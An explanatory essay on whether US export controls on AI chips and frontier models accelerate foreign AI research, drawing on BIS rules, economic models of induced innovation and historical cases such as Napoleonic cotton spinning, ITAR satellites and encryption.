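# Does restricting foreign access to frontier AI speed up foreign AI research?

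## What is restricted, and what would count as speeding foreign research up?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before goods, software, technology or services reach certain foreign countries or persons. The United States has long controlled exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022 it added controls on advanced computer chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep the chips from China. In June 2026 it also briefly applied export controls to two AI models that customers were already using. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system.

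The restrictions are meant to delay foreign progress. An analyst at the think tank CNAS (2023) described one round of the rules as an attempt to slow China's growth in chips, supercomputing and AI. Critics argue that a country cut off from American technology will put more money and talent into developing its own, and may advance faster than if it had kept buying. Both sides can cite real events, partly because the restrictions cut off access to very different things and partly because "faster" has several meanings.

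### What a government can withhold

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run them. Compute comes from specialised chips, which were the first target of restrictions. The controls of 7 October 2022 barred Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers, from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as the think tank CSIS explained in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. BIS restricted chipmaking equipment in the same rule, since a country that cannot buy the chips may try to make them.

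The first version of the controls defined a restricted chip partly by its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, and manufacturers could easily work around that limit, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. A year later, BIS dropped that criterion and extended the controls to more chips and tools, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the licence requirement by buying through a subsidiary abroad, because since November 2023 the requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered. BIS restated the headquarters rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

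But a developer can also rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. As IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out, the chip rules restricted sales but did not clearly cover rentals. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, and the House later passed a revised version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In November 2026, without waiting for Congress, BIS required licences for the chips in data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies on a large scale.

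Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the file containing them and enough chips can run and modify the model without asking its developer. Some companies publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights to themselves and sell only the use of the running model. Their customers send in text and receive an answer, either through a chat page or through a programming interface (API) that connects the model to their own software.

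That last kind of access, to hosted models, is the easiest to take away. Chips already delivered keep working and downloaded files can't be recalled, but a company can switch off a hosted model within the hour. The legal basis for restricting this access is also the weakest. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic rested on the opposite view.

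### Licences, lists and letters

An exporter can sell goods that require a licence if officials approve the application, and their decision depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS will probably approve some applications, depending on the exporter, the customer and the national security interests at stake, according to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). A change of review policy can therefore open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled goods. BIS made such a change for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026.

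The Entity List restricts sales to named foreign organisations by requiring American firms to apply for a licence (The China Project, *The latest U.S. chip export controls*). In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities at once, most of them Chinese (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*). S&P Global (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, BIS had added no entities since October 2025, the longest pause since 2008.

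BIS has turned more often to the is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without any general rule. Nvidia and AMD announced in April 2025 that they needed licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and similar products. BIS appears to have imposed the requirement by such letters, according to Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter. BIS can issue these letters quickly because, as its head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress, they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letters are also hard to foresee, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) warns that the practice makes the requirements more volatile and open to sudden reversal. Because a letter binds only the company that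 receives it, competitors may keep selling similar products.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) count a conversation or a look at equipment as a release if it reveals the technology. So if a chip designer in California shows controlled plans to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, their company needs the same licence it would need to send the plans to China. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States and people with certain protected statuses, such as refugees.

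The rule is based on the idea that people carry knowledge with them. That reasoning applies less well to a running AI model, because a user receives answers but never sees the source code or the weights. BIS nonetheless treated access to Anthropic's models as a release, and its order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mayer Brown notes that one of the letter's two legal grounds was a provision on military intelligence that applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered every foreign person in the world.

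### The AI Diffusion Rule

The broadest of these measures, the AI Diffusion Rule, never took effect. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it sorted the world into three tiers. It would have let eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, import chips with effectively no restriction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most of the world fell in between, and Crouse (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*, gives India, Switzerland and Mexico as examples.

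For each country in the middle tier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of licences until the country had received its allocation of chips, and refuse them after that. Small orders did not count towards the allocation. Large data-centre operators from the United States and allied countries could obtain a single authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. These terms come from BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).

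The rule also contained the first export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days of continuous work to reach that threshold. BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even above the threshold, since there is little point in withholding a model when a better one is free to download. Each release of a stronger open-weight model, including a Chinese one, would therefore have narrowed the control.

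The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS stopped enforcing the rule immediately, but the text remained in the regulations. BIS formally removed most of it, including the legal category for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

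| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | CSIS |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the interconnect criterion, controls more chips and tools, and extends the Entity List | Access Partnership |
| December 2024 | BIS tightens the chip and equipment rules and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List | CSIS |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
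| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the rescission of the Diffusion Rule and stops enforcing it | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifts the requirement on 30 June | HSF Kramer |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS extends chip licensing to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Morrison Foerster |

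### Four meanings of "accelerate"

People who say that a restriction accelerated foreign AI research may mean only that effort increased, such as when the government announced a fund, companies hired engineers, or investors paid for new chip factories. Increased effort is the easiest thing to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of speed, because a country may have to spend more just to replace what it used to import.

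A stronger claim is that the restriction sped up research in absolute terms, so that the country's scientists reached a given level of capability earlier than they would have without it.

The claim can also be about the capability gap, meaning how far the best foreign models trail the best American ones. Analysts usually give this gap in months, which they have to infer from test results. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated network intrusion of 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Converting that difference into months requires knowing when American models passed step 17, and a test of another skill could give a different gap.

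Finally, there is self-reliance, the degree to which a country can make the chips and models it needs without foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski think that states with little AI industry of their own could gain control over running models, but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace. For example, a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is safe from a sudden cutoff but still depends on someone else to make the next model.

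A country can gain on one of these measures and lose on another. Suppose a country trails the best American models by ten months and imports all its AI chips, and the United States then stops the sales. Two years later, the country spends twice as much on AI as before, makes half its chips at home and trails by eight months. If it would have trailed by only five months with imported chips, and American progress is the same in both cases, the restriction has left it three months further behind. The policy could still reasonably look like a failure, because the country's effort and self-reliance have grown and the gap has narrowed since the sales stopped.

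Restrictions may also slow American AI progress if US chipmakers lose their Chinese customers and cut their research budgets as a result. China would then trail by less, even if its own research had not sped up.

### The missing comparison

The verdict in that example depends on the five months, a figure nobody can observe in real life. China has been under the chip controls since 2022, so any claim about their effect on its research rests on an estimate of how that research would have gone with unrestricted access to chips.

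Comparing the years before and after the controls does not isolate their effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and spending on AI then rose steeply in many countries, whether or not they faced restrictions. China had also already made technological self-reliance a national priority in its 13th (2016) and 14th Five-Year Plans, so some of the later investment in domestic chips would have come anyway.

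The controls also did not cut China off completely. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier limits. DeepSeek's success is therefore evidence about research under a partial restriction, and a poor guide to the effects of a strict one. The timing of any effect is also hard to determine, because companies and governments respond to restrictions they expect. For example, a middle-tier country that began planning its own data centres and models in early 2025 was reacting to expected caps that never applied to it.

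Researchers can try to estimate what would have happened without a restriction by looking at a group it did not affect. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) did this with software developers in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of a public code project to work on themselves, for projects related to language models around the dates of major US policy events. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 on the Chinese side and by 0.012 on the American side. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced compute.

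The comparison uses American developers to estimate what Chinese developers would have done if Washington had not acted. The short window is a strength, because a slow-moving cause such as a five-year plan cannot easily explain a jump at a particular date. But the comparison is valid only if activity in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and a popular Chinese model released in the same weeks could have made them diverge. Jin and colleagues therefore report an association and do not claim to have shown cause. They also measured effort, using forks. Forking a project is free, and a rise in forks over some weeks does not show whether Chinese models became better sooner than they would have if their makers could have bought all the chips they wanted.

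## Why might being cut off make a country's research faster or slower?

When a country loses access to American chips or models, its researchers lose tools they were using, but its companies and government gain new reasons to invent and invest. Since the 1930s, economists have studied how scarcity affects invention, mostly for scarce labour. In their theories, the outcome depends largely on how easily people can replace the missing input.

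### Scarcity and the direction of invention

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. A laboratory that cannot buy more chips, for example, has more to gain from an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that Chinese developers have concentrated on computing efficiency because of export restrictions and tighter financing. Some of the savings came from accepting less accurate results more than from better methods.

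*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that pull inventors in opposite directions. The price effect makes inventions that save scarce inputs more valuable, because those inputs are expensive. The market-size effect favors inventions that work with abundant inputs, because they have more potential users. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily users switch between inputs. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in the relative price of one input leads users to cut its quantity relative to the other by about 2%. Inventors work on saving the scarce input when the elasticity is below 1, because the price effect is then stronger, and on making better use of the abundant input when it is above 1.

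During the American Civil War, a naval blockade cut British mills off from the southern United States, where they had bought most of their cotton. Indian cotton was available, but it was harder to clean and spin. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) found a sharp rise in British patents for the machines that prepared Indian cotton, peaking three years into the war. The two cottons were fairly close substitutes, so inventors found better ways to use the one they could get.

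Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, are much harder to replace. When China restricted exports of them in 2010, prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them surged outside China. Exports from the foreign industries most dependent on rare earths then grew faster than exports from other industries, so the restriction ended up helping some of the companies whose supply it had cut.

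Both responses are possible in AI. A Chinese chip can do much of the work of an American one, so engineers have reason to write software that gets more out of Chinese chips, as the mills did with Indian cotton. Engineers' labor is a poorer substitute for chips, so they also have reason to look for ways to train models with less computation.

But a change in what people invent does not necessarily make an industry advance faster. British cotton output fell by as much as half during the war, despite the new machines. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that innovation made up for almost all of the economic loss outside China. Saving compute may also be harder than saving rare earths, which many products contain only in tiny quantities.

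A later paper, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010), shows that scarcity speeds up technical progress as a whole if new technology makes an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable. For example, a machine that replaces weavers reduces what an employer gains by hiring another weaver, so a shortage of weavers encourages people to invent such machines. If new technology instead makes each worker more valuable, as most standard growth models assume, a shortage discourages invention because there are fewer workers to use the technology.

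The effect of a chip shortage on AI research depends partly on whether better algorithms make an extra chip more or less valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The old design needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the better algorithm was worth more to those with more chips. If most algorithmic progress is like this, a chip shortage weakens the incentive to look for it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and one other advance whose benefit also grows with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, but they extrapolated from experiments on very small models.

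### A protected market and a reason to spend

Export controls also remove a competitor to domestic chipmakers. A Chinese company that would have bought Nvidia's chips may have to buy from Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips. Huawei can spend the revenue on its next design. Its customers' engineers find faults in the chips and write software for them, which makes them easier for the next customer to use. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

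A supplier benefits from extra demand only if it can increase production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Any benefits from the extra demand also take years to arrive, while laboratories lose access to foreign chips immediately.

A cutoff can also make a government more willing to subsidise domestic chips. Officials who want such a subsidy normally have to explain why anyone should use a domestic chip when a better foreign one is for sale. After a cutoff, they can argue for the subsidy on grounds of national security, and companies that used to compete have more reason to cooperate.

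China's drive for self-reliance began before the chip controls, so the controls can explain only part of its spending. Even so, some critics think the United States imposed them too early and should have kept China dependent for longer, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

### What researchers lose

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it and comparing the results. A laboratory with a third of the chips can run only a third as many tests of the same size. The researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of export controls and limited capital.

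Researchers disagree about how much this shortage slows the discovery of new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and the hardware used to develop them. A limit of eight H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used to train AI, would have ruled out only about half of them. The paper concludes that chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But the hardware requirements are rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s in 2028.

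A few chips may be enough to find an idea, but a laboratory needs many more to learn whether it works in a large model and to benefit from it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that even the strictest controls would not stop progress but would probably slow it, because the largest gains depend on compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more training compute. According to that paper, clever algorithms matter more for fitting existing capabilities into smaller and cheaper models. A country short of chips might therefore become very good at making efficient models and still fall behind at the frontier.

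Engineers also learn from using the best products. A chip designer with access to Nvidia's newest system can study its performance and see where a domestic chip falls short. Scientific exchange brings similar benefits, and *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) warns that restrictions on exports and collaboration slow scientific progress. China may have less to lose than it once did, because by 2025 Chinese patents were more likely to be linked to Chinese research than to research from any other country.

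A country that is cut off must put some of its talent into rebuilding what already exists elsewhere. An engineer who writes a domestic replacement for Nvidia's software makes the country more self-reliant, but other countries already had that software. Published research doesn't always spare people this work, because companies keep much of their knowledge to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

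When a restriction covers models, researchers also lose a tool. AI models write code and help plan experiments, so losing access to them can slow a laboratory down even if all its chips are still running. After the June 2026 order, foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had to find other models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, international access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

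### The cost to the restricting country

The restricting country's companies may lose revenue that would have paid for research. The loss can outlast the restriction if foreign customers redesign their products to avoid American parts or move to a competitor that can still sell to them.

Innovation at American chip companies has shown little sign of harm so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no negative effect. One likely reason is that a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning some customers away, since it can sell the same chips to others. A company that sells access to a model, and can serve one more customer at little cost, would find it harder to replace the lost revenue.

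Restrictions can also shelter companies in the country that imposes them from pressure to improve. In the rare-earth case, Alfaro and colleagues found that productivity in the Chinese industries that used the most rare earths fell relative to other industries. Those industries still had plentiful supplies, so they had less reason to economise.

### How much extra effort would be enough?

An illustrative example shows how these gains and losses might balance. Suppose a country's research output R depends on its compute C and its research effort E, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and hours:

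R = C^0.4 × E^0.6

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses the same form to model research by scientists with computers, but the exponents here are invented for the example. C, E and R each equal 1 when the country faces no restriction.

Suppose a restriction cuts compute to one-third of its former level. If effort stays the same, output falls to (1/3)^0.4, or about 64% of its former level. If effort rises by half, output recovers to only 82%. The restriction speeds up research only if effort rises to more than 3^(0.4/0.6), or about 2.1, times its former level.

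The threshold depends heavily on the exponents. If compute has the exponent a, effort has the exponent 1 − a, and the country keeps a share c of its compute, effort must rise by a factor of (1/c)^(a/(1 − a)) to keep research from slowing. The table gives this factor for three values of a and three values of c.

| Exponent on compute | One-third of compute left | Half left | Two-thirds left |
|---|---|---|---|
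| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A fairly modest increase in hiring and funding could make up for the lost chips if research depends mostly on people, but the country would need more than five times the effort if research depends mostly on compute.

Smuggled and rented chips lower the threshold by raising the share of compute the country keeps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total compute in April 2026 at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. This included about 460,000 from legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, 452,000 from smuggling and just over a million rented in data centres abroad. The estimates are very uncertain, especially for rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling through 2025 at 660,000, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

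By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and rental roughly doubled the compute available to China. If they did the same in the example, the country would keep two-thirds of its compute instead of one-third, and the increase in effort it needs would fall from 110% to about 30%. A leaky restriction could produce the worst result for the country that imposes it, because it could alarm the other side into a large effort while taking away few of its chips. But this depends on how useful the extra chips are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones.

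Stricter enforcement would deprive a country of more compute, but it might also lead that country to put more effort into its own research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow evasion to continue.

The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means that enough extra effort can always make up for lost compute. A more general formula lets the elasticity σ vary:

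R = (0.4 × C^r + 0.6 × E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 2.58, a country whose compute falls to one-third needs only about 1.6 times its former research effort to maintain its output. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would bring output back to only 83% of its former level. As σ approaches zero, output falls to one-third along with compute, however many people the country hires.

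Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted total research compute, but about zero when they counted how many experiments near the scale of a frontier model a company could run. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was one-third of its training compute, so we can't tell from this data which estimate is right. The difference matters a great deal for a restricted country because, if researchers need experiments near frontier scale, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them each year as frontier models grow.

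The factors in the table are multiples of the effort the country would have made without the restriction. Suppose its effort would have risen by half anyway because of a worldwide boom in AI. With one-third of its compute left and an exponent of 0.4, the country would then need about 3.1 times its original effort to progress as fast as it would have without the restriction. An observer who saw effort triple might conclude that the restriction had sped up research, when it had slowed it slightly.

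### Withholding a model that others can replace

Chips are an input to research, whereas a hosted model is a finished product that a rival may already have matched or may soon match. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation. In it, a laboratory has an AI model that can help both attack and defend computer systems. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders an early copy before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

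If the laboratory withholds its model, other people look for a substitute, which they may build, steal, distil (train on another model's outputs) or download as a foreign open-weight model. Commey assigns a rate to finding an adequate substitute, λ_S for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and λ_D for ordinary defenders. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ_S is 0.95 per year and λ_D is 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43.

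Commey's main result is that withholding gives adversaries better access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In the baseline, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute after a year, compared with 50% for defenders. If the model were equally useful to both groups, publishing it at the start would therefore have made more difference to the defenders.

This doesn't mean the laboratory should publish. Commey's measure of welfare also includes opportunistic attackers, who would not find a substitute by themselves, and the lasting harm from weights that nobody can withdraw once they are published. Commey weighs these against the benefits of wider use and the number of defenders each policy reaches. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. But the share for controlled access ranged from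 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model then does not reduce that state's capability, but it still deprives defenders of a tool. The policy makes sense only if it prevents enough misuse by others and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose.

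The effect of withholding a model depends heavily on what counts as an adequate substitute. A foreign model might match the withheld one at finding software flaws but be worse at carrying out an attack unaided, in which case withholding would still delay the attack. A substitute can also be available but hard to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and a government agency can get these far more easily than a small hospital.

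Commey's model covers access to finished AI systems and does not measure the speed of research. Its main results also assume that people find substitutes at fixed rates, which leaves out the possibility that a cutoff prompts a country to build a substitute sooner. If that country then published the weights, everyone else would get a substitute sooner too. Chip controls may instead slow the training of future substitutes, but as Commey points out, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

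## What happened when other technologies were withheld?

Critics of the AI restrictions often point out that foreign countries built their own versions of earlier technologies, such as satellites and encryption, after the United States limited exports. Supporters can point to the Cold War embargo on the Soviet Union, whose computers stayed behind American ones for decades. The best-measured case is much older and concerns cotton.

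### French cotton spinning

In the late eighteenth century, British inventors built machines that spun many cotton threads at once. Until 1843, Britain banned the export of these machines and the emigration of workers who understood them. The French government sent spies to obtain the machines and paid at least 100 foreign workers to build them. But in 1790 France had only about 900 spinning jennies, an early type of these machines, while Britain had 18,000. French spinners had the blueprints but little of the skill that comes from running the machines.

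From 1806, Napoleon tried to weaken Britain by keeping its goods out of continental Europe, which unintentionally protected French spinners. Smugglers still brought in British yarn, but the war lengthened their routes to northern France far more than those to the south. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) used this difference to estimate how protection from imports affected French spinning.

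Juhász took ship movements from a shipping newspaper and worked out the cheapest route from London to each French department, or district, before and during the wars. A kilometre by sea counted as 0.15 kilometres by land, because sailing was cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 of these land kilometres. Juhász then estimated this equation for 88 departments in 1803 and 1812:

S = α + δ + γ × ln(D)

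S is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants, and D is the distance from London. α captures the permanent differences between departments, such as their rivers, and δ captures changes common to all departments between the two years. The estimate of γ was 33.11, so doubling a department's distance from London added about 23 spindles per thousand inhabitants. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which had faced less British competition, showed no such pattern, so some other effect of the war is less likely to explain the result.

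The number of spindles in France as a whole rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million in those nine years. Each extra spindle that a department owed to the blockade in 1812 led to two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and was a net exporter by the end of the blockade. In the published version of the study, Juhász (2018) also found higher industrial output per person in the protected regions, though this effect had faded by the late nineteenth century.

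The French industry was large but inefficient. Pseudoerasmus, an anonymous blogger on economic history, quotes an estimate in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (2016) that French spinners in the late 1850s produced about 40% as much per worker as British ones, roughly what Britain had achieved in 1830. French yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than British, even though French wages were over a third lower. France banned British textiles until 1860, and Pseudoerasmus suspects that this long protection helped to keep the industry backward. Juhász agreed in reply that France was uncompetitive with Britain in cloth, but argued that it could hardly have moved into factory production so early without the blockade.

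The blockade kept out yarn, which French spinners were trying to make themselves. They could still buy raw cotton, though at a higher price. But French weavers needed yarn as an input, and in one northern department it cost them two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade.

A ban on selling American AI chips to China affects Chinese chipmakers much as the blockade affected the spinners, but it affects Chinese AI laboratories as the blockade affected the weavers. The chipmakers also face controls on manufacturing equipment, which more closely resemble Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines. French spinning grew slowly under that ban until the blockade, although Pseudoerasmus thinks the ban was evaded too often to have mattered much.

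Juhász has warned against applying the result too widely. In *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), an article from the American Economic Association, Juhász said that such protection works only for countries behind the technological frontier. Chinese chipmaking is behind that frontier. Juhász added that multinational companies now move technology and people across borders much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without protection.

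### Satellites without American parts

In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites and their components under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. Two American companies had allegedly helped China work out why Chinese rockets carrying American satellites had failed. Under ITAR, a European manufacturer that used even one minor American part needed the US government's permission to sell the finished satellite abroad.

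The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without parts covered by American arms-export rules, in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites covered by the rules and turned to European and Israeli suppliers. China also developed its own model, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The same essay estimates that the rules had cost American manufacturers $2.5 billion to $6 billion in sales by 2006.

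Europe could still buy American satellite parts. The Departments of Defense and State reported in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences in 2011 for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and another 4% with conditions. The two departments still concluded that uncertainty about licences had encouraged other countries to design satellites without American parts. Equivalent parts were available elsewhere, so buyers could easily avoid even a small risk of refusal.

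Critics of the rules also pointed to the American share of the world satellite market. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cited an industry association's figures, in which the share fell from 75% to 45% in nearly two years. But Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, notes that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. If the association counted this way, most of the satellites behind the 45% were ordered before the new rules existed. The collapse of the telecommunications boom also hit American manufacturers hard in those years. In the figures Hoffner cites, which start lower than the association's, the American share fell from 63% in 1996 to 1998 to 41% in 2002 to 2005, then recovered to 69% in 2013 with the rules still in force.

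The "ITAR-free" satellites had also contained ITAR-controlled American parts all along. In August 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, said its American suppliers had been mislabelling controlled parts as unrestricted since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. The company had already dropped the product line by then.

Hoffner also questions whether the rules created European competition. The United States had controlled satellites as weapons from 1976 to 1996 too, and Europe did not respond with a comparable effort. By the 2000s European companies were more capable and had other reasons to expand. The rules probably moved some orders to Europe and sped up China's satellite programme, but the evidence for a lasting loss of American leadership is weak.

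### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States restricted exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The government then allowed 56-bit keys for companies that planned to add a way of recovering the keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to guess as a 40-bit one. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how many American companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad.

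Foreign programmers could make stronger encryption products without American ones because researchers had been publishing the underlying mathematics since 1976. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

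The German company Brokat shows how quickly a newcomer could benefit. It offered banks stronger encryption than the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported. Within about four years, it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market.

These figures do not show how much of the growth the controls caused. Demand for encryption was rising everywhere as the internet spread, and Hoffman and colleagues did not update their count of American products, so they could not compare foreign and American growth rates. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

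The United States announced in September 1999 that it would remove most of its encryption export restrictions, and it issued the new rules in January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). James Lewis of the think tank CEPA writes that American companies then overtook their foreign competitors. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, later found 546 foreign products, very few of them from the 1999 list. So the controls do not seem to have done lasting damage to American companies, but they failed to prevent foreigners from getting strong encryption.

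### Satellite navigation and supercomputers

The United States never cut Europe or China off from its GPS navigation system, though people sometimes add it to this list. Until May 2000 the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept control of the system afterwards. China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellites in 2000 and completed a global system in 2020. Europe launched a test satellite for its own system, Galileo, in 2005 and began offering services in 2016, after spending more than €10 billion. Both systems work well, and ordinary phones now combine their signals with GPS signals.

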